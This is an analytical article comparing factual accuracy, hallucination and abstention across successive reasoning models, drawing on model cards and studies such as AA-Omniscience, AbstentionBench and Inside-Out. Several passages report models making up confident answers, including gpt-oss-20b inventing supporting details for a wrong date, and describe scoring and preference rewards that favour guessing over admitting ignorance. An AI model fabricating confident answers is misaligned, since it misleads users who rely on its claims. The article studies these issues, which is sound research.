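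GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but its wrong answers are a smaller share of all questions, about 37% against 49%. The rate rose only because it is measured over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and these fell from 61% of all questions to 43%. The GPT-5.5 figures are second-hand, and its reasoning effort may not match GPT-5's, but the effect of these problems would have to be very large to turn an 18-point rise in accuracy into a decline.

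### Anthropic's models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's models come in several classes, including Opus and the generally more capable Mythos. Since June, Anthropic has released each Mythos-class model in two versions with identical weights. Mythos is for vetted organisations, and Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Opus and Mythos releases were interleaved during 2026. In date order, their cards show factual scores dropping from Mythos Preview in April to Opus 4.8 in May, and again from Mythos 5 in June to Opus 5 in July. Both drops are from a Mythos model to an Opus model. Within each class, the net score on AA-Omniscience rose from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

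The largest reported rise is also between models of different classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the company's most capable frontier model to date. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of that card, reports that Mythos Preview had 70.2% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It also reports 60.1% for Mythos Preview and 41% for Opus 4.6 on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions.

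These numbers are read from bar charts, and the 46% is approximate, but Anthropic's later results also support an increase. In the June comparison, Mythos Preview had the highest net score of the earlier Claude models on SimpleQA Verified. The 24-point rise is also far larger than the margin of error, which is about four points for two unrelated results on 1,000 questions. But the rise doesn't show that reasoning training improved the model's recall, because Mythos Preview may be larger than Opus 4.6, have trained on different text, or decline fewer questions.

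Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives the fullest comparison, covering four tests. Mythos 5 had a higher net score than every earlier Claude model on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience. Its results on SimpleQA Verified and ECLeKTic, a Google test of factual recall in twelve languages, were within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's.

In the same card, Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's gain in net score mainly to abstaining when uncertain, and Mythos 5's to answering more questions correctly. Abstaining can raise the net score even if accuracy stays flat or falls slightly. Opus 4.8 still gave the fewest wrong answers in the group on three of the four tests, although Mythos 5 had the better net score.

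Anthropic also tested prompts that referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user had forgotten to include, where the model should ask for the missing item. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the item's contents in 82% of cases, down from 94% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic connects this fall with the gains on factual questions, because in both settings Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline.

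Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports results only on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. The model's net score was 49 on the scale from −100 to 100. Its accuracy was "11% higher" than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucinations were 6% higher. If these are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 abstained 17 points less often than Opus 4.8 and gained five points in net score, from about 44.

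In Artificial Analysis's own test of the two models, Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This increase need not contradict Anthropic's 6%, because higher accuracy again shrank the rate's denominator.

The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in September is the closest thing to a decline in Anthropic's recent results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 57 on the public questions, slightly below Mythos 5's. The newer model abstained less often and answered more questions correctly, so its accuracy rose, but its net score fell because its incorrect answers increased by slightly more than its correct ones.

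Anthropic says that the difference in net score is within the error bars, and a rough calculation supports this. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the net score, so the variance per question is the attempt rate minus the square of the net score, with both as fractions. If Anthropic asked each of the 600 public questions once, the 95% margin of error on a score of 57 is about four to seven points, depending on how many questions the model declined, so a slight fall is well within the margin.

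Opus 5.5, which Anthropic also released in September, has a net score of 48 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for AA-Omniscience v1.1. That is one point below the 49 Anthropic measured for Opus 5, but the difference doesn't establish a decline, because the scores come from different testers and v1.1 leaves out the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores. Determining whether factual scores rose or fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would require results for both models on the same version.

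### Where accuracy did fall

Three comparisons within one model line do show lower or possibly lower accuracy.

The clearest example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its model card for R1-0528, the May 2025 update of the reasoning model R1, lists 27.8% correct answers on SimpleQA, down from 30.1% for the original. DeepSeek says the update came from more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, so a change in model size is unlikely to have caused the fall. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 points, so the fall of 2.3 points is probably more than sampling error. The card lists only correct answers for this test, so it is unclear whether R1-0528 gave more wrong answers or declined to answer more often.

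SimpleQA scores also fell between OpenAI's small models, by two points from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both scores come from the GPT-5 card, so a change in test conditions between cards cannot explain the gap. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none, and the answers it withheld could easily account for two points.

The remaining case is Mythos 5 on SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic reports that its accuracy was within a percentage point of Mythos Preview's and does not list this test among those on which Mythos 5 set a new high, so its accuracy was equal or up to a point lower. A drop that small would be within the margin of error, which for one model alone is 2.8 points at 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions.

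Published results may understate how often scores fall, because developers choose which tests to include in a model card. A developer whose model did worse on SimpleQA could report a different test. Tests run by outsiders are less exposed to this problem, and scores on them have also risen sharply. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 43 in August 2026. Particular model lines may still have declined, but a general loss of factual accuracy in reasoning models would be hard to reconcile with this rise.

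### Different measures have different leaders

On Artificial Analysis's October 2026 leaderboard for AA-Omniscience v1.1, a different model leads on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The published figures are enough to work out how two of these models behaved. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of all questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% incorrectly. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. Its accuracy is (*s* + *h*) / (1 + *h*), or about 59%, where *s* is its net score and *h* its hallucination rate, both as fractions. The remaining values follow from these, subject to rounding.

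| Model and setting | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about nine more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise.

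Argon is even more cautious. It is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 48%. It therefore gave no complete answer to roughly half of the questions or more. A model can have the lowest hallucination rate while answering far fewer questions correctly than its competitors.

The same split appeared when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the net score, but 15th on the measure based on the hallucination rate.

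### What else differs between two models

Two tests of the same weights can give very different scores. In the September card, Mythos 5 has a net score slightly above 57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5, which has the same weights, at 43 on the full original set. This gap of at least 14 points is nearly three times the apparent gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

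The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference, because Jackson and colleagues selected the public questions to produce about the same scores as the full set. Anthropic and Artificial Analysis may have used different prompts, graders or levels of reasoning effort. Anthropic's grading also lacks the "partially correct" grade, so it may mark as correct some answers to which Artificial Analysis gives no credit.

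Fable 5 also differs in its safeguards, which include classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as biology or cybersecurity. When a classifier is triggered, an older Opus model may answer instead. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and notify the user, but the developer interface does not switch by default. Depending on the setup, a tester may therefore record an answer from another model or no answer at all.

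Fallback has already complicated other tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes an exam made up of long tasks, about 35% of which Fable 5 refused. It sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the response. The evaluators had to report separate results for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and tasks that Opus 4.8 contributed to.

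AA-Omniscience includes health, science and software questions, some of which might trigger the classifiers. But fallback to Opus 4.8 alone cannot easily explain the 14-point gap. If Opus 4.8 scored about 44 in Anthropic's test, sending it every question would still have produced a score of about 44. Blocked questions would lower the score more because they count as zero, but the safeguards would have had to block about a quarter of the test to produce the gap.

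Artificial Analysis labels its current results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback", so the answers may come from more than one model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested a system that used Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for blocked requests about biology or AI research. If such a system scores differently from Mythos 5.1, the difference could come from the safeguards, from any difference in the weights, or from both.

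Reasoning effort also varies. On v1.1, Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% at the Max setting and 67% at Xhigh. This one-point difference is as large as some of the differences between generations. Settings with the same name at two companies may not involve the same amount of reasoning, and a developer can change the default from one model to the next.

Access to tools can outweigh all of these differences. OpenAI introduced o3 and o4-mini as models that combine reasoning with web browsing and other tools, but closed-book tests measure them without those tools. Models score close to 100% on SimpleQA Verified when they can search, so a series that mixes results with and without search would show large rises and falls caused by changes in web access, not in knowledge.

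Training data is harder to account for. Anthropic says the training data ends in May 2026 for Opus 5 and in June 2026 for Mythos 5.1. A later cutoff should add few answers to SimpleQA, because all of its questions could be answered by the end of 2023. It could matter more for the public part of AA-Omniscience, which has been online since November 2025, so both models may have been trained on the questions and answers. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions and found no general advantage on the public ones, but Anthropic's results are more exposed to this problem because it used the public set.

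The cutoff also does not show what the developer added to or removed from the training data. A successor could train on more code and fewer local histories, and lose the founding dates of small towns despite having newer data. Model size matters too, but developers of proprietary models seldom publish it. Testing two models under identical conditions would remove the differences in prompts, graders, tools and fallback, but it would separate the effect of reasoning training from changes in size or data only if both models started from the same base model.

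## How much of a score change comes from answering more or fewer questions?

Even under identical test conditions, two models can differ in accuracy only because one answers more questions. Published totals rarely show the size of this effect, but they do limit how large it could be. In several of the comparisons between a newer model and its predecessor, the limits are so wide that the lower-scoring model could have more factual knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that vary a single model's reasoning effort while its factual knowledge stays the same.

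### Splitting accuracy in two

For the invented models A and B, multiplying the attempt rate by correct given attempted gives accuracies of 0.80 × 0.5625 = 0.45 and 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Even if the first factor measured only caution and the second only knowledge, there would be no single correct way to divide the three-point fall between them, because the split depends on which factor is changed first. Changing the attempt rate first lowers accuracy by 11.25 points, and changing correct given attempted then raises it by 8.25. In the opposite order, accuracy rises by 11 points and then falls by 14.

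A bigger problem is that the second factor also depends on caution. A model that becomes more cautious mostly drops the answers it is least confident about, which are usually wrong more often than the rest. Suppose model A withheld the 200 answers it was least confident about, of which 30 were right and 170 wrong. It would then have 420 correct answers, 180 incorrect ones and 400 abstentions, exactly like model B. Its score for correct given attempted would rise from 56.25% to 70%, even though it had learned no new facts.

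Model B attempts 200 fewer questions than Model A and gets 30 fewer right, which is 15% of the difference in attempts. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempts 51 fewer per 100 questions than o4-mini and gets two fewer right, or about 4% of the difference. o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions it attempted. Two explanations fit these totals. The newer model may be very good at declining questions that o4-mini got wrong, and it may also know some answers that o4-mini did not, which would offset some of the correct answers it lost by declining.

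### Comparing models at equal caution

A fairer comparison holds the share of questions answered constant. This requires a confidence level for each answer, so that a researcher can rank the answers and see how the error rate changes as the model answers more. Model A's 800 answers might look like this:

| Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Share of all questions answered | Error rate among answers |
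|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most confident | 180 | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 400 most confident | 320 | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| 600 most confident | 420 | 180 | 60% | 30% |
| All 800 | 450 | 350 | 80% | 43.75% |

Plotting the last two columns gives a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, which statisticians call a risk–coverage curve. Model B's published result is a single point, with 60% of questions answered and 30% of those answers wrong. In this example the point lies on A's curve, so the two models do equally well when both answer 60% of the questions. If A's error rate at 60% were 35%, B would be the better model there, and if it were 27%, A would be.

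The published totals are not enough to calculate what A's error rate would be if it answered only 60% of the questions. It would be 25% if all 450 correct answers were among the 600 most confident, and about 43.75% if A's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right. B's error rate of 30% is between the two, so either model could be better.

There are several ways to measure confidence. Wei and colleagues used the frequency of a model's most common answer over 100 attempts. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, such as 75%, and comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

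The curve still depends on both how many answers a model gets right and how well its confidence separates the right ones from the wrong ones. If two models know the same facts, the one whose confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right would make more errors when answering 20% or 40% of the questions. At 100%, the model has to answer everything, so ranking answers by confidence no longer matters. That makes 100% the best point on the curve for comparing how many correct answers two models can produce.

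### If the models had to answer everything

Published scores limit where that end of the curve can be. Suppose a model keeps all the answers it has given and must now also answer the *n* questions it declined. If it gets a share *r* of those right, its accuracy becomes:

(*c* + *r* × *n*) / *N*

Since *r* lies between 0 and 1, accuracy lies between *c* / *N* and (*c* + *n*) / *N*. The table gives these bounds for the invented models and for two real pairs.

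| Test | Model | Correct | Not attempted | Accuracy if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | A | 45% | 20% | 45% to 65% |
| Invented | B | 42% | 40% | 42% to 82% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 24% to 25% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 22% to 74% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 37% | 47% to 84% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 8% | 59% to 67% |

The ranges for A and B overlap, so B's lower score does not show that it lost knowledge. If B had to answer every question, it could score anywhere from 23 points below A to 37 points above it.

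B trails A by 30 correct answers but declined 200 more questions. If both models answered the questions they had declined and got the same share right, B would overtake A once that share exceeded 30 / 200, or 15%. B probably needs a smaller share than that, because a more cautious model also declines questions for which it has a fairly good candidate answer. If A got none of its 200 declined questions right, B would need 30 of its 400, or 7.5%, to tie.

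For gpt-5-thinking-mini the requirement is even lower. It would match o4-mini's 24% by correctly answering two of the 52 questions it declined, again about 4%. To match o4-mini's best case of 25%, it would need three. Informed guesses at a year or a country could well be right that often, so the two-point fall in accuracy is very weak evidence that gpt-5-thinking-mini knows fewer facts.

A score can also rise because a model answers more questions. The newer o3 scored 12 points higher than o1 on PersonQA, but its range of possible scores lies inside o1's. o1 would match o3 if both models answered the questions they had declined and got about 41% of them right. That rate seems high for the questions they were presumably least sure of, so at least part of o3's gain probably reflects answers that o1 could not have given. The accuracy gain of Mythos 5.1 is uncertain for a similar reason, since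 it also came with more attempts.

For very cautious models, the bounds are so wide that they are almost uninformative. Claude Opus 4's range on SimpleQA Verified is 19.2% to 83.7%. Outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound for DeepSeek's R1-0528 without knowing how many questions it left unanswered.

A researcher can narrow the range by rerunning both models with a prompt that forbids abstention. The bounds assume the earlier answers would not change, but a new prompt might change some of them. Forced answers also include more lucky guesses, so this test measures how many correct answers a model can produce, which is somewhat more than it knows.

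### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

If accuracy is the main score, a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to make a model answer more questions. OpenAI makes this argument in the research paper that accompanied its post on hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later published it in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

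The 2025 paper begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out the way it can work out the spelling of a rare word. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's error rate when writing statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate when judging them.

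A finished model can avoid these errors by learning to say "I don't know". OpenAI argues that later training does too little to teach this because most tests give no credit for it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks OpenAI examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

If a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *p* points, the expected score for answering is:

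*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)

The expected score for guessing is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *q*, the chance of being right, is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Accuracy scoring sets *p* at 0, so any guess is worth making. To reward answers only above a confidence of *t*, a test should set the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*). For 75% this gives 3, although the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake.

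OpenAI compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini to show how accuracy scoring can favour the model that guesses more. o4-mini, the older model, is slightly more accurate but gives far more wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The comparison does not show that accuracy scoring made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

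A benchmark also doesn't directly change a model's weights. It matters only if developers train or select models with the score in mind, or if the training rewards have the same flaw. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one such reward. When developers train models on human preferences, raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

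Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, already penalise errors. OpenAI argues that a few such tests have little influence beside the hundreds that reward accuracy, and that the main benchmarks need to change. Even with better reasoning or access to search, models will face some questions that have no available answer, and whenever a search fails, accuracy scoring still favours a guess over an abstention.

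Choosing the right penalty is harder. A wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer about a football match, so no single penalty suits both. OpenAI accepts this and proposes stating a confidence threshold in each test's instructions, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. One model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the threshold is unstated, a model that suits one penalty will usually answer too often or too rarely for another. The proposal works only if models can act on a stated threshold, and the paper does not establish whether current ones do.

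The incentive to guess also can't be the whole explanation, because some models abstain often even though accuracy dominates the leaderboards. Claude Opus 4 and gpt-5-thinking-mini each declined more than half of the questions in their tests, so developers can evidently train against the incentive. How much of any particular score it explains has to be measured, because it can't be determined from a survey of scoring rules.

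Knowing more might also make abstaining harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. A larger successor could therefore attempt more questions because it has partial knowledge of more subjects, even if its developer did nothing to encourage guessing.

### One model at different levels of effort

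Comparing a model with itself removes most of these complications. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several levels of reasoning effort, without search or other outside sources. They used 800 random questions from SimpleQA and all 824 questions from FRAMES, which often require a model to combine several facts, such as the year Picasso died and which Pink Floyd album came out that year.

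Some models have an effort setting, and others let users limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. For models with neither, Zhao and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped reasoning.

More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. But the share of all questions that models answered incorrectly often changed. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model from DeepSeek.

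Zhao and colleagues then compared the answers question by question. For models that made more errors at higher effort, they checked how the model had responded at lower effort to each question with a new wrong answer. For models that made fewer errors, they checked what replaced the wrong answer at higher effort. The table shows how often the model had abstained at the effort level where it didn't give the wrong answer.

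| Model on SimpleQA | Wrong answers with more reasoning | Other response was an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | More | 76.5% |
| Grok-3 mini | Fewer | 93.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fewer | 88.8% |

Most of the change came from questions the model answered at one setting and declined at the other. Very few of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided became correct answers. The extra errors by gpt-oss-20b cannot be due to lost facts, since the weights were the same throughout. When two different models are compared, a drop in the correct-given-attempted score might also come from a difference in which questions they answer.

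The percentages describe changes in wrong answers, so they do not show how much of a change in accuracy comes from willingness to answer. The smaller effects are also uncertain. With 800 questions, the margin of error for a single score is up to about 3.5 points, so Grok-3 mini's 4.4-point fall could partly be chance. The study also varies how long a trained model reasons, which is different from training a model to reason.

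A model might become more willing to answer because it spends more of its reasoning supporting an early guess. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question about a researcher's award. At high effort, it started with "maybe in 2005", invented details that seemed to support the date, including the contents of a list it could not look up, and became fairly sure of a wrong answer. When the model answered SimpleQA questions wrongly, its final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias.

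By contrast, asking five of the models each question up to 15 times and taking the majority answer reduced wrong answers for all five. Most of the improvement again came from abstentions. Of the wrong answers that the vote removed for o3-mini, 79.6% became abstentions and 20.4% became correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little gain in accuracy. A model works only from the question and its weights, however long it reasons, so its final answer cannot contain more information about an arbitrary fact than the weights do. If the weights contain nothing about someone's birthday, and all 365 dates are equally likely, their formula implies an error rate of at least 88%. Pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The limit doesn't rule out gains when the weights contain the fact but the model at first fails to retrieve it.

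The prompt also had a large effect. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for them, which means the two models' results are not directly comparable with the others. This is a problem for the proposal to state confidence thresholds, because a simple request for caution can make some models decline most questions.

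### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that it can, on a different kind of question. They combined 20 datasets, totaling more than 35,000 questions, many of which have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. For example, a user gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight, so a good response asks for it.

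To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and the other was s1.1, based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which they abstained, was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where such models usually do best.

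Two further experiments support this result. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of its training. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, and then declined after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat or worsened. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

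The grader agreed with human judgement on 88% of a sample, so individual results contain some error. The choice of questions is a larger limitation for factual scores. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, and the model has to judge whether it knows the answer. In AbstentionBench, the model mostly has to notice that the question is flawed or that nobody could answer it. A model could get worse at one task without getting worse at the other.

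In early SimpleQA results, by contrast, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognise when they do not know an answer. The models compared may differ in more than reasoning training, so these results are weaker evidence of cause than the comparisons in AbstentionBench, but they do come from closed-book questions. Reasoning training can therefore raise or lower the attempt rate, probably depending on what the developer rewards.

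### Unfinished answers and refusals

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a reward for long reasoning, which produced an extreme case of unfinished answers. A correct answer earned one point, and every response, right or wrong, earned up to one point in proportion to its length. A response that reached the 6,144-token limit without a correct answer therefore earned 1 point, nearly as much as the 1.16 points for a correct response of 1,000 tokens.

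The models' responses soon approached the limit. The share with a final answer that a program could read fell to about 35% for the smallest model and about 40% for the largest, but accuracy among those answers hardly changed. If 90% of the readable answers were right, a model that gave readable answers to 40% of the questions would score only 36% overall. He et al. also found that the extra reasoning became increasingly repetitive.

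Their experiment used only mathematics problems and a reward designed to study length, so it does not show how often unfinished answers occur in factual tests. Zhao and colleagues found the problem in Google's Gemini 2.5 models on SimpleQA. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy by more than 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the models often could not finish reasoning within the lower limit. The models learned no new facts, yet these gains are larger than any of the falls in accuracy between successive reasoning models.

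Safety measures can also produce abstentions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares how often several models refused queries in a set of safety tests. OpenAI's o1 refused around half, which DeepSeek thinks was due to strict controls on the system around the model. Without such controls, DeepSeek's own models refused relatively few queries but gave more unsafe responses. These rates do not apply to SimpleQA, which tests factual recall rather than safety. But if safety training led a model to refuse 50 questions it used to answer correctly on a 1,000-question factual test, its accuracy would fall by five percentage points even though the facts remained in its weights.

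Researchers can often tell unfinished answers, safety refusals and admissions of ignorance apart by reading the responses. They can then follow up by raising the output limit for unfinished answers, switching off external filters for safety refusals where the developer allows it, and asking for a best guess where the model said it did not know.

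## Can a model hold a fact and still fail to state it?

A best guess shows what a model can state when it has to answer, but its weights may hold more than that. How much more depends on what counts as knowing a fact. Researchers have used at least five criteria:

- The model states the fact at least once, perhaps only after many attempts.
- It states the fact reliably, even when the wording of the question changes.
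- It ranks the correct answer above false ones, for example by giving it a higher probability.
- It recognises the correct answer when someone proposes it, alone or among other options.
- It carries the fact in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

### One question, several verdicts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Inside-Out* where these criteria give different results. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so the correct answer is Volvo Buses, or just Volvo, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

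The table shows three scores for each candidate answer. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The third comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
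|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

A test that asked the question once would probably record "BMW" and mark it incorrect. In 1,000 attempts, the model produced "Volvo" at least once, so it meets the weakest criterion, but it never produced "Volvo Buses". When asked to check "Volvo Buses", it accepted the answer with a probability of 0.98, but it accepted "BMW Group" just as readily.

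Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But every candidate, including "Volvo Buses", scores below 0.5, so using 0.5 as the cutoff for a correct answer would reject them all.

### Comparing scores from outside and inside the model

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

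*K* = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

The Volvo question has two correct and four incorrect candidates, which makes eight pairs. *K* is 3/8 with the probability of generating the answer as the score, 5/8 with the model's own check, and 8/8 with the probe. Full knowledge of a fact requires a *K* of 1. In principle, *K* is an average over all wordings of a question, but the study used only one wording to save computing time.

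External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods also use its activations. The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external method could. It uses three external methods to approximate all possible ones: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's own check of the answer. The internal method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations.

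The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. Each was tested on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These types of question have a single clear answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and another language model graded them. They then added the reference answer if it was missing, which was the case for 64% of the questions on average.

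The probe had a higher *K* than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative differences in *K*, not the share of facts that were hidden, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% advantage. The best external method was always the model's own check, and the probe's advantage was small for Llama mainly because Llama's checks were relatively good.

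For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The share falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any form, that the reference answer had less than a 1% chance of being generated, and that *K* was 1. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain this, because an answer with even a 0.3% chance per attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time.

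The practical benefit was smaller. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% with each model's most likely answer to 23.7% when the probe chose among the sampled answers. If the reference answers missing from the samples had been added, the probe would have chosen correctly 32.0% of the time. Most of the potential gain was lost because the models never generated the answers that the probe would have chosen.

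### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Calderon and colleagues use only a model's replies, so they could also test proprietary models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data. One article describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

In one test, the model receives the article up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. In another, it receives the same text, but a question about the bassist's name replaces the last sentence. If more than half of its gradable replies to either test are correct, the fact counts as encoded, meaning the weights contain it.

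A fact counts as known only if the model can also state it without the article. The model gets eight attempts at each of four questions, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band, and must be right more than half the time on each question. The calculation excludes abstentions and partly correct replies, so a model's caution affects the results less than it affects accuracy.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning. They measured encoding only without reasoning, because a model that reasons might infer a fact it had not stored. The table shows the results for six models as percentages of the facts. It leaves out facts that a model did not encode and knew only through reasoning, which were at most 3.2%.

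| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 had encoded about three-quarters of the facts it did not know. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model was missing far fewer facts than the smallest, but it held more facts that it could not recall. Rare facts are also often encoded but not recalled. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

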